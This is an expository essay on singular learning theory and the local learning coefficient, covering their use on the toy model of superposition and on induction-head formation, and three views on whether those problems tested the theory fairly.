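# Toy Models of Superposition and Induction Heads as Test Cases for Singular Learning Theory

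## The theory and the two Anthropic problems

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2000 and set out in a 2009 monograph. It covers statistical models, including neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. From 2023, a group of researchers outside the AI laboratories applied the theory to neural networks under the name developmental interpretability, a program that studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Its first two test cases came from work that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. One was the toy model of superposition, a network so small that one can draw its solutions as polygons. The other was the formation of induction heads, a copying mechanism that appears early in the training of language models.

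### Why neural networks are singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights and biases; w denotes the full list of them and d their number. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix describes how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. When it is positive definite, a small step in any direction has a measurable effect on the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular.

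A straight line fitted to a cloud of points is a regular model, because any change to the slope or intercept gives a different line. A model with two weights in a chain, whose output is a·b·x, is not regular. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 compute the same function, and both lie on a curve of settings that all compute it. At a = b = 0, changing only one of the weights has no effect on the output.

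Networks of ordinary size contain many such freedoms. A ReLU neuron passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Swapping two neurons in the same layer also changes nothing. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Rescaling and swapping are possible at every parameter setting, but only some settings have neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero, so the amount of freedom varies from place to place. Researchers in the field call this freedom degeneracy and picture it as a property of the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the loss over all parameter settings.

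The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a trained network has learned. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) support this by citing work on pruning (deleting weights from a trained network) and distillation (training a small network to copy a large one). They aim to replace the parameter count with a measure that accounts for degeneracy.

### The posterior, the free energy and Watanabe's formula

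A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters w, and updates it on the data to get a posterior distribution, rather than choosing a single best w. Let L(w) be the average loss over n samples, where the loss on a sample is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The posterior weight of w is then proportional to exp(−n·L(w)) times the prior, so a lower loss means more weight, and the contrast sharpens as n grows. Almost nobody trains large networks this way. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which moves a single w in small steps to reduce the loss. But Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes as currently the best understood method for singular models.

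The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior weight before normalization, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. Because of the logarithm, a region whose free energy is 5 lower than another's holds about 150 times as much. With many samples the differences in free energy usually become large, and then nearly all of the posterior sits in the region with the lowest free energy.

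Watanabe's central result describes how the free energy grows with the number of samples:

F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n

Here w* is the best point in the region. The first term is its loss multiplied by the number of samples, which measures how badly the region fits the data. The second term is a penalty for complexity. The learning coefficient λ measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around w*, and greater degeneracy means a smaller λ and a smaller penalty. The full formula also includes the term −(m − 1)·log log n, where the multiplicity m is a positive integer, and this term vanishes when m = 1. The remainder stays bounded as n grows and includes the contribution of the prior.

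In a regular model λ is always d/2, half the number of parameters, so every minimum has the same complexity penalty. In a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often well below it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview of the field for mathematicians, calls this the theory's version of the slogan that learning prefers simple solutions, where "simple" means a small λ rather than few parameters.

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n, so the loss matters more as data accumulate. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 at its best point and λ = 2, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 5. With 100 samples, the free energy is about 19 for A (10 for the loss, 9 for complexity) and 32 for B, and nearly all of the posterior lies in A. With 10,000 samples, the free energy is about 1,018 for A and 946 for B, and nearly all of the posterior lies in B. The two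 free energies are equal at roughly 2,300 samples. Around that point the posterior moves from the simpler, less accurate region to the more complex, more accurate one, which is called a Bayesian transition. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior concentrates around one point as data accumulate and increasingly resembles a bell curve.

The arithmetic above leaves out the lower-order terms, as researchers commonly do when they apply the formula. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) combines them into one quantity per region and treats it as a constant. Leaving them out is harmless when n is very large, but it can shift the crossing point when two regions have nearly equal loss and nearly equal λ.

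Watanabe's proof also requires the loss to be a negative log likelihood, the average just described, and to be smooth in a strong mathematical sense. Another condition is relatively finite variance, part of which is that all the best parameter settings give the same predictions. This condition holds automatically when some setting of the model reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in experiments where another network of the same design generated the data. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

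### The local learning coefficient

The number λ can be defined geometrically, without using the posterior. For a minimum w* of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than a small threshold ε. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε raised to the power λ when m = 1, with an extra logarithmic factor for larger m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, of w*. Lau and colleagues adapted it from Watanabe's learning coefficient, which describes the whole parameter space.

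With a single parameter w, we can calculate λ by hand. Suppose the loss is w² and the threshold is 0.0001. The settings with a loss below the threshold lie between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval 0.02 wide. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval 0.2 wide. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the interval for w² by a factor of 100, to 0.0002, and the interval for w⁴ by a factor of 10, to 0.02. Since 100 is 10,000^(1/2) and 10 is 10,000^(1/4), λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

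λ depends on how fast the interval shrinks as the threshold falls, not on its width at any one threshold. With a loss of 100w², the valley is much steeper and the first interval is only 0.002 wide, but it still shrinks by a factor of a hundred, so λ is still 1/2. The LLC therefore does not measure curvature, which is why Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, warn against thinking of it as the breadth of a basin.

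When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to λ add up. Hoogland and colleagues give several examples with three parameters. If the loss is quadratic in all three, λ is 3/2. If one of them has no effect on the loss, λ falls to 1. λ is also 1 if the loss is quadratic in one parameter and quartic in the other two. So one can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters, in which a quartic direction counts for half. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives usually used to measure flatness, cannot distinguish a quartic direction from one that has no effect on the loss, because both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum.

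The definition also explains the λ·log n term. The factor exp(−n·L) gives substantial weight only to settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of those settings is roughly (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ·log n.

A low LLC means that a solution takes little precision to specify within a particular model, and the same function could have a high LLC in another. Lau and colleagues, partly in reply to a critic, constructed a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table. The identity function is simpler by any everyday standard, but in their model it has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the Bayesian learner is biased towards the table. They regard the example as contrived and suspect that this is less of a problem in realistic networks, but they offer this as a direction for research.

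### Estimating the LLC

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few families of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, small perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks among them. For everything else there is an estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced. It starts from a trained parameter w* and takes a few hundred or a few thousand noisy steps around it. Each step combines the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. The procedure, which is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, records the loss as it goes, and the estimate is

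λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

If the landscape around w* is very degenerate, the random steps mostly lead to places where the loss is barely higher than at w*, so the estimate is low. The formula also gives the correct values in the one-parameter example. If the loss is w² and the sampler visits each w with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, sampled in the same way, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the result is 1/4.

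The procedure has two settings to choose. The inverse temperature β sets how much the loss counts against the noise, and it multiplies the size of the data set. Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n, following earlier work by Watanabe. For a million samples, β is then about 0.07, which gives an effective data set of about 72,000 samples. Hoogland and colleagues found it better to sample at a higher temperature and replace n with the batch size, since large values of n force the sampler to take very small steps. The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled back towards w*. If γ is too small, the sampler drifts to a better solution nearby and the estimate no longer describes w*; if γ is too large, the sampler explores little. The theory does not determine the right value of γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, the quantity that the estimator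 targets equals the LLC, and they leave the proof to later work.

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which have no non-linear step between layers. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out their learning coefficients exactly, and Lau and colleagues compared the exact values with their estimates for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The two agreed closely, including when ordinary training had found the minimum. This is a strong check, but the geometry of deep linear networks is unusually well understood. For an image classifier whose true λ is unknown, Lau and colleagues use only comparisons, for example between two networks that differ only in learning rate.

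Later work shows that the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. *Exact Algebraic Computation* notes that there is no known guarantee that the sampler converges. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network after careful calibration, and 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another network. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and no calibration fixed this.

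Researchers also use the LLC outside its definition. It is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but developmental interpretability studies networks that are still in training and have not reached one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and apply the estimator throughout training anyway, because earlier experiments had given reliable-looking values away from minima and their own estimates were stable as long as the localization was strong enough. They also found that settings that worked at the end of training could fail earlier, when the sampling was less stable. At most points on an LLC curve over training, the validity of the estimate therefore rests on experience with the estimator.

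### The toy model of superposition

The first problem comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. This is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out to demonstrate one possible cause, which it calls superposition. The hypothesis is that a network can hold more features (properties of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, but if each is rarely present, the interference seldom matters and the network benefits overall.

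Their model is an autoencoder, a network that has to squeeze its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The input x has n entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W maps x to a hidden layer with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix maps it back. The output is

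x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature weighted by its importance. Every column of W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents one feature, and its length shows whether the network represents the feature at all.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both as an antipodal pair, one as +1 and the other as −1. With the pair, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is present, the reconstruction is perfect, because ReLU removes the negative value on the other output. When both are present, they cancel and the information is lost. So the pair is the better choice only when the features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues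 calculated the loss of each arrangement and found that the curves cross. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the crossing, which they describe as a first-order phase change, by analogy with the melting of ice. Networks they trained across a grid of sparsities and importances showed the same pattern.

Without the ReLU, the network learns the m most important features and ignores the others, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, the arrangement of five features in two dimensions depends on sparsity. When the features are dense, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it represents four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent all five, as the corners of a pentagon. In the pentagon, each feature overlaps positively with its two neighbours, and the ReLU alone does not remove this overlap. The trained network has slightly negative biases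 that cut off the overlap, and somewhat longer weight vectors that make up for the reduced output.

The same shapes appear in larger models. In one experiment, Toy Models of Superposition gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 hidden dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at particular values: 1/2 for features in antipodal pairs, 2/3 for features in triangles, and 2/5 for features in pentagons, where five features share a plane. When the data changed gradually, the shape first deformed and then switched abruptly to another. In one case, the paper started from a regular pentagon and made one feature rarer than the rest. Once that feature was about two and a half times rarer, the best solution became two antipodal pairs, with the fifth feature dropped.

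Sudden changes also occurred during training, with the data held fixed. In a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupied stayed level and then jumped, and the loss dropped sharply at the same moments. In another network, with six features in three dimensions, training passed through separate regimes, each visible in the loss curve and each corresponding to a simple geometric rearrangement. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. They described the topic as a detour and left it for others to investigate.

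*Toy Models of Superposition* also says that the geometry seems in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there is a good chance it is at least partly peculiar to the toy model. It says that what carries over to real networks is "very unclear". Gradient descent has difficulty with two hidden dimensions, the easiest case to visualize, so each model had to be trained several times and only the best result was kept.

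Chen and colleagues simplified the toy model by assuming that each input has exactly one feature present, which makes the loss tractable enough to calculate λ for the polygon solutions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the original architecture and gives all features equal importance.

### Induction heads

The second problem concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information to each position in the text from selected earlier positions. In earlier work on very small transformers, Anthropic researchers had found a pair of heads that together continue repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of a language model's ability to use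 its context comes from this mechanism.

The two heads must be in different layers, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head. Suppose the text has mentioned Mrs Dursley and now reaches the word "Mrs" again. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, has copied into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head, in the later layer, compares the current token with this information, attends to "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

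Such a circuit is hard to trace through the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens are random so that knowledge of language doesn't help to predict them. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and increase the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

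*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures in-context learning broadly, as the degree to which prediction improves further into a text. Its score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more in-context learning, although the paper reverses the sign in its main argument. The two positions were chosen somewhat arbitrarily, and the paper reports that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

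In checkpoints from 34 transformers, the score changed abruptly during training. The difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, at about the same value for models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a small bump in the loss curve, the only place where the curve was not convex. For large models, the window covers perhaps the first 1 or 2 percent of training. Single-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump, and showed little in-context learning.

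Some predictions improved over the bump and others got worse. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models after the transition were better at completing later appearances of "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter". The "Mrs Potter" predictions got worse because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about its predecessor, which lets one layer do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models at test time. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They had no removal experiments for the large models, but they showed that some heads that pass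 the copying test also do more abstract work. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one such head attended to the matching word across English, French and German sentences.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. It describes its evidence as preliminary and indirect. The evidence is causal and strong for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large ones. The paper also acknowledges three weaknesses. There were only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could appear simultaneous when they were not. The transition might be the point at which a network learns to combine its layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several. A constant in-context learning score after the transition does not prove that the same mechanism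 keeps producing it.

They also thought the transition was worth studying for its own sake. If capabilities can form abruptly, so can dangerous behaviour, and in this case a change visible in the overall loss curve coincided with the formation of induction heads, an identifiable part of the model. Six months later Elhage and colleagues cited the transition as similar to the jumps in their toy model.

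## Three views of what the borrowed problems did for the theory

The program's first public document, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), named Anthropic's papers on superposition and induction heads as its main motivating examples. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in July 2023, after a conference in Berkeley on SLT and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had been studying Watanabe's theory for some years, co-wrote it with Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden. The other three founded the nonprofit Timaeus in October 2023 to pursue the program.

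There are three views of what the two problems did for the theory. They may have given SLT a fair test, which it passed. They may have tested it too weakly for the result to be strong evidence. Or they may have narrowed the program by tying it to sudden changes and to one company's models and measures. The third view is compatible with either of the others, because a theory can pass a test while the program around it becomes too narrow.

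### Why the program began with these two problems

Most interpretability research studies finished networks. The 2023 post proposed following a network through training and explaining its structure one phase transition at a time, much as biologists explain an animal by following the embryo. It gave three reasons for concentrating on transitions. First, researchers had already found many of them. Second, they should be easy to spot, because measurable quantities change sharply when a system reorganizes. Third, they may be similar across networks, and a general science of network structure would need that similarity.

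The post's five examples were the two Anthropic papers and studies of how the chess program AlphaZero acquires chess concepts, why performance improves with scale, and how networks learn in steps from unlabelled data. Only the toy model and induction heads had their own lines in the work plan.

The group planned six months of sanity checks before building new tools. In that time they would finish analyzing the toy model, analyze induction heads in the same way, and then move on to networks for other tasks, from vision to code, whose final structure they already knew. In each of these other networks they would detect transitions with several measures, including the loss and the learning coefficient, and save a copy of the network at each transition. They would sort the weights into those that changed, those that controlled the change and those that played no part, then compare what they found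 during training with the structure at the end. By the end of the six months, they wrote, they should know whether developmental interpretability "has legs".

The plan rested on the conjecture that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. Hoogland and colleagues conceded that the two kinds of transition differ, because a Bayesian transition changes a whole probability distribution, whereas a training run is a single path through parameter space. In physics, likewise, a single particle has no phases. They still expected a link because the shape of the loss landscape governs both.

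In a discussion under *Announcing Timaeus*, the October 2023 post introducing Timaeus, one of the program's researchers described a spectrum of transitions, ordered by how much of the network they involve. This helps explain why the two problems belong together. Induction heads and in-context learning are at the large end, because their arrival changes how the whole network computes. Putting features into superposition is at the small end. In a language model, a rearrangement of a few features would be hidden by everything else the network is learning, but it is visible in the toy model because that network contains nothing else.

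The researcher expected the group to understand large transitions first and to work down the scale as its tools improved, just as physicists need more powerful instruments to study shorter distances. In the same reply, the researcher described how this could go wrong. There might be a few large transitions that anyone can see without new theory, many tiny ones that only enormous computing power could resolve, and nothing in between. If the transitions that matter for safety were all tiny, the program would not be useful, even though SLT was right about them.

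### The case that the test was fair

The researchers in the program are the main defenders of this view. They can point out that they did not make up the phenomena. Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues had already described the jumps in 2022, for their own purposes and with their own measures, so nobody could have designed the toy model's polygons or the timing of the induction bump to suit Watanabe's formula.

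The toy model is also small enough to give exact answers, at least in the simplified version that Chen and colleagues analysed. These matter because the theory could have failed here. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an AI safety podcast interview, Murfet told Filan (2024) that in a real system with limited samples, the lower-order terms of Watanabe's formula might have hidden the predicted transitions. A year earlier, he said, he and his colleagues had been sceptical even about toy settings. By May 2024 he considered the match between theory and Bayesian transitions in toy models quite solid, both empirically and theoretically.

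Known problems also let other people check the work. If a new measure shows a change when induction heads form, anyone can compare it with the measures that Olsson and colleagues defined. Murfet put much weight on such comparisons. He told Filan that if the LLC keeps matching structure that researchers can confirm with independent metrics, the missing proof that ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning will come to seem academic. Outsiders have used the toy model in the same way. Lakkapragada (2025), a statistician at Yale, used it and a network that shows grokking to test a hypothesis about the rate of transitions. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly.

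Some evidence suggests that the theory's own measure, the learning coefficient, adds information even in the toy case. In a reply under the 2023 post, Murfet called training and test performance lagging indicators. In the group's limited experience, which included the toy model, the learning coefficient showed that a transition was under way before those measures did. He did not know whether the signal came early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

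In February 2024, seven months after the plan, Timaeus published *Timaeus's First Four Months*, which described the basic premises of the program as "now validated". The report named two main uncertainties. The first was whether anyone could estimate SLT's quantities at a useful scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. On this, the report cited the accurate LLC estimates for deep linear networks. The second was whether structure forms in phase transitions at all. Here it cited the toy model, where the LLC detects the transitions, and two small transformers in which the group had found stages.

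*Timaeus in 2024*, published in February 2025, went further and claimed to have validated SLT within deep learning theory. The claim covers the predictions that neural networks learn in stages, that these stages correspond to particular structures in the training data, and that researchers can discover the stages by measuring how the local geometry of the loss landscape changes. The support comes mostly from small transformers trained on text, linear regression problems or sorting lists. The review includes induction heads as one of the structures whose formation the LLC tracks, but it does not cover the toy model of superposition, since the work on that model dates from 2023.

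The review treats correct predictions about toy models as good news for SLT but adds that "this alone is not enough for the research to make a difference". It leaves open whether the techniques will work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and whether the understanding gained will make any AI system safer. It does report LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters, and says that a few hundred samples often yield consistent measurements. Consistent measurements can still be inaccurate, and Murfet had told Filan that the absolute values for language models were most likely wrong and that he trusted the changes in them more.

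So the claim to have validated SLT covers small models and fairly general predictions, but not the free energy formula as a quantitative description of large networks. In 2024, Murfet said it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions are relevant to very large models.

### The case that the test was weak

One can accept all of these results and still think they are weak evidence for SLT. A result supports a theory to the extent that it would have been surprising without the theory. If the jumps had already been published and other explanations also account for such jumps, observing them again with a new instrument should not change anyone's opinion of SLT much.

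Both sets of jumps had been published by the end of 2022, and Elhage and colleagues had already identified the geometric rearrangements behind theirs. A researcher looking for stages in a language model's training in 2023 therefore knew in advance where at least one of them would be. Researchers in the program knew even more about the toy model. When Hoogland and colleagues published their plan, they reported that they had already verified by hand how transitions in training relate to Bayesian ones in that model. The plan's first sanity check therefore completed a partly successful analysis, and its success was not very surprising.

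The choice also favoured cases where the theory was likely to do well. Timaeus was open about this in its announcement, describing its approach as "starting with smaller systems where transitions can be definitively shown to exist". This is a sensible way to develop an instrument, because researchers need to know what it should show. But it can't answer what Timaeus calls, in the same announcement, the strongest critique of the program, that nobody knows how common transitions are, because the systems were chosen for having them.

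Another weakness is that, in the language model, researchers first computed an LLC curve over training and divided it at its plateaus, and only then looked for the behaviour that had changed in each stretch. With enough candidate behaviours, one can usually find something that changed. Murfet told Filan that without the other results, a story about the small bumps in the loss curve would feel like "tea leaf reading", and that only someone who knows the stages are there can see some of them in the curve.

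The vocabulary also changed after the measurements. The 2023 post had proposed looking for phase transitions, arguing in part that they are easy to find. By February 2024 the group had found that the changes in its transformers were not necessarily fast in training steps, and it began to speak of "developmental stages" instead. Timaeus explained the change openly, and it can be defended on the grounds that SLT's transitions happen as the number of samples grows, and the theory never specified how many steps of gradient descent a transition should take. Still, a prediction that allows slow changes as well as sudden ones is harder to refute.

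Defenders of the program can reply to this argument that the theory also led to something new. Timaeus says it found "hidden" transitions in its two transformers by looking for the changes in geometry that SLT predicts. Carroll, a co-author of the paper on those transformers, describes the method as agnostic about the model and the data, meaning that it requires no prior idea of what the network is learning. If that is right, the known induction bump served to check the method, and the hidden stages were the discovery. The strength of this reply depends on whether the hidden stages are real and whether measurements that need less computation would have revealed them.

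Rival explanations are the most serious part of the case. In the discussion under *Announcing Timaeus*, a commenter asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in the training of non-toy networks. The commenter wrote that many loss curves are S-shaped, but that the formation of induction heads probably has nothing to do with a shift between minima of some energy. A simpler account is multi-component learning, in which a capability needs several parts and each part is of little use until the others exist.

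A two-weight network with output a·b·x is enough to produce a loss curve with a plateau and then a steep drop. Suppose the correct output is x and the loss is (1 − ab)². The gradient on a is proportional to b, and the gradient on b to a, so both weights learn slowly while they are small. If both start at 0.01, the loss is 0.9998. When both have grown to 0.1, the loss has fallen only to 0.98. Over the next stretch of training, which is about a third longer, both weights reach 0.9 and the loss drops below 0.04. Explaining this curve requires no posterior or learning coefficient. An induction head also depends on a previous-token head, so a similar account may well apply to it.

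The reply from the program distinguished two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, as in the example above, training lingers near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) and then moves to another. A Bayesian transition is a jump of the posterior. SLT can be used to ask whether a Bayesian transition underlies a given dynamical one. The researcher argued that, with enough samples, the only real requirement is that the LLC be higher at the later point than at the earlier one. Otherwise nothing would make the posterior start out at the earlier point. Researchers can check this requirement by estimating both LLCs.

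Both sides then agreed that the small examples of multi-component learning are dynamical transitions, and that the toy model of superposition has real transitions. The commenter asked only that people say which meaning of "phase transition" they intend when they cite one another's work. The researcher granted that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy size, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

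This exchange shows how the two explanations could both be right, since one concerns the path of training and the other the landscape around it, but it doesn't make the test much stronger. A network that has just acquired a new ability probably needs its weights specified more precisely, so its LLC should rise under most accounts of learning. A rise in the LLC when the loss drops is therefore weak evidence for SLT in particular. A better test would be a stretch of training in which the loss stays level and the LLC falls. Watanabe's formula favours this change, because the simpler of two equally accurate regions has the lower free energy, while multi-component learning gives no obvious reason to expect it.

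### The case that the problems narrowed the program

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical alignment researcher, reviewed the post by Hoogland and colleagues for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023 posts. She called the program one of the most interesting in alignment because it tries to understand deep learning directly and has a powerful mathematical tool for doing so. Her first reservation was that it makes phase transitions its central object. She thought the focus should be generalization, a trained network's ability to handle cases it has not seen, which SLT might explain whether or not there are phase transitions.

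Watanabe's theory includes a result about generalization that is as fundamental as the free energy formula. For a Bayesian learner with a large number n of samples, the average error on new data exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has a λ of 500, so after 100,000 samples its excess error is about 0.005 nats. A singular model with the same number of parameters and a λ of 50 has an excess error of about 0.0005 nats, and neither calculation involves a jump.

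Kosoy gave two reasons for preferring this part of the theory. First, methods for aligning AI systems have to generalize correctly from the data available, so it would help to know which conditions guarantee this or at least rule out catastrophic failure. Second, human behaviour also comes from a learning process, so a sufficiently general theory might help to infer people's values from what they do. She also listed two missing pieces, neither of them specifically about sudden changes. SLT needs an extension from ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out for large models, to practical training methods, and it needs an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

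Murfet's remarks in 2024 give her some support. He told Filan that nobody had systematically connected the theorem about generalization to the test error of a network trained in the ordinary way, and that very few people were working on it. The group was spending most of its effort on developmental interpretability, and Timaeus expected this to continue through 2024.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had argued in the opposite direction in a 2023 comment on the post itself, well before Kosoy's review. Hoogland and colleagues had justified their focus on transitions by the hope that enough of a network's structure forms in them. Wentworth thought this undersold the case. He argued that things change slowly within a phase, so observers have time to see where the behaviour is heading, but that extrapolation fails at a transition. In his view, this makes transitions the moments that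 matter for safety, however much of the network's structure forms elsewhere.

Wentworth's argument is a good one for watching sudden changes, but it is weaker if the changes are slow, because it depends on surprise. The stages that the group found in its transformers were not necessarily fast in training steps, so an observer could in principle have watched a slow one unfold. His argument also gives no reason to expect that a capability such as deception would arrive suddenly. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, kave expresses a more basic doubt, having been unable to see what others found exciting about phase transitions.

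The 2023 post shows how far the idea had shaped the program. It lists four ways the program might fail, and all four concern transitions. Transitions might be too rare, too frequent to sort by importance, too large to be simpler than the whole network, or too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of it. There was some evidence against the worry about size, such as experiments in which networks learned well even though training could change only a few directions in parameter space. To illustrate the worry about rarity, the post describes a scenario in which large structures such as induction heads form in transitions and almost everything else develops gradually. The program could therefore succeed completely on induction heads, its second test case, and still fail overall.

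The researcher Naomi Saphra had already proposed an alternative, that anyone who analyses a trained model should run the same analysis on copies saved during training. Hoogland agreed in the comments that the two proposals overlap, and said the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. Saphra's proposal doesn't depend on whether learning is sudden.

Few people explicitly defend the other half of the charge, that the program became tied to Anthropic's models and measures. Kosoy does not mention Anthropic's role and calls her reservations minor, so the argument has to be pieced together from the program's own choices. Two of the five original examples came from Anthropic, and the group took up those two first. For induction heads, it also adopted existing definitions, including the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues had devised. If Anthropic's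 researchers had been interested in different structures in 2022, the tests of SLT might have looked different.

There are good reasons to doubt that this influence was decisive, because the interest in jumps also comes from the theory. Watanabe told the 2023 conference that phase transitions dominate learning in singular models, and Murfet regards the jumps of the posterior as the main thing a newcomer should know about SLT. Murfet came to the subject through Watanabe's book, and the analogy with developmental biology grew out of his thinking about how those jumps might explain structure in networks. On this view, Anthropic's papers supplied examples for an idea that the group would have pursued anyway.

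The research program later broadened. In February 2024 Timaeus announced two further directions, one on how predictions change when the input distribution shifts, and one on which kinds of programs learning tends to find. That November, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Filan (2024), Hoogland discussed work on SLT outside developmental interpretability. By early 2025 Timaeus said it aimed to understand how training data give rise to behaviour, through the loss landscape, the course of learning and the algorithms inside the model. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk Hoogland (2025) gave that September, likewise presented SLT as a way to relate data to internal structure. These descriptions give generalization a much larger place than the 2023 post did, which is roughly the shift that Kosoy wanted. If the borrowed problems narrowed the program,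 they did so mainly in its first year or two.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence exists on each of them.

- Did SLT predict anything about the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had not already found, and could the prediction have turned out wrong? The claim of a fair test depends on this more than on anything else, because only the toy model allows exact calculation.
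- Does a theory of Bayesian learning describe networks that engineers train by gradient descent? If it doesn't, a success with the posterior of a small model says little about how real networks develop, and the word "transition" covers two unrelated things.
- Did the LLC reveal anything about the formation of induction heads that the loss curve and the measures of Olsson and colleagues had not? If it only confirmed the known bump, the test was weak. Stages that other measures miss would count for the theory.
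- Did the program depend on Anthropic's problems? This turns on whether its methods gave results on tasks that Anthropic had not defined, and on who was setting its questions and paying for the work.

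## What the theory predicted in the toy model of superposition

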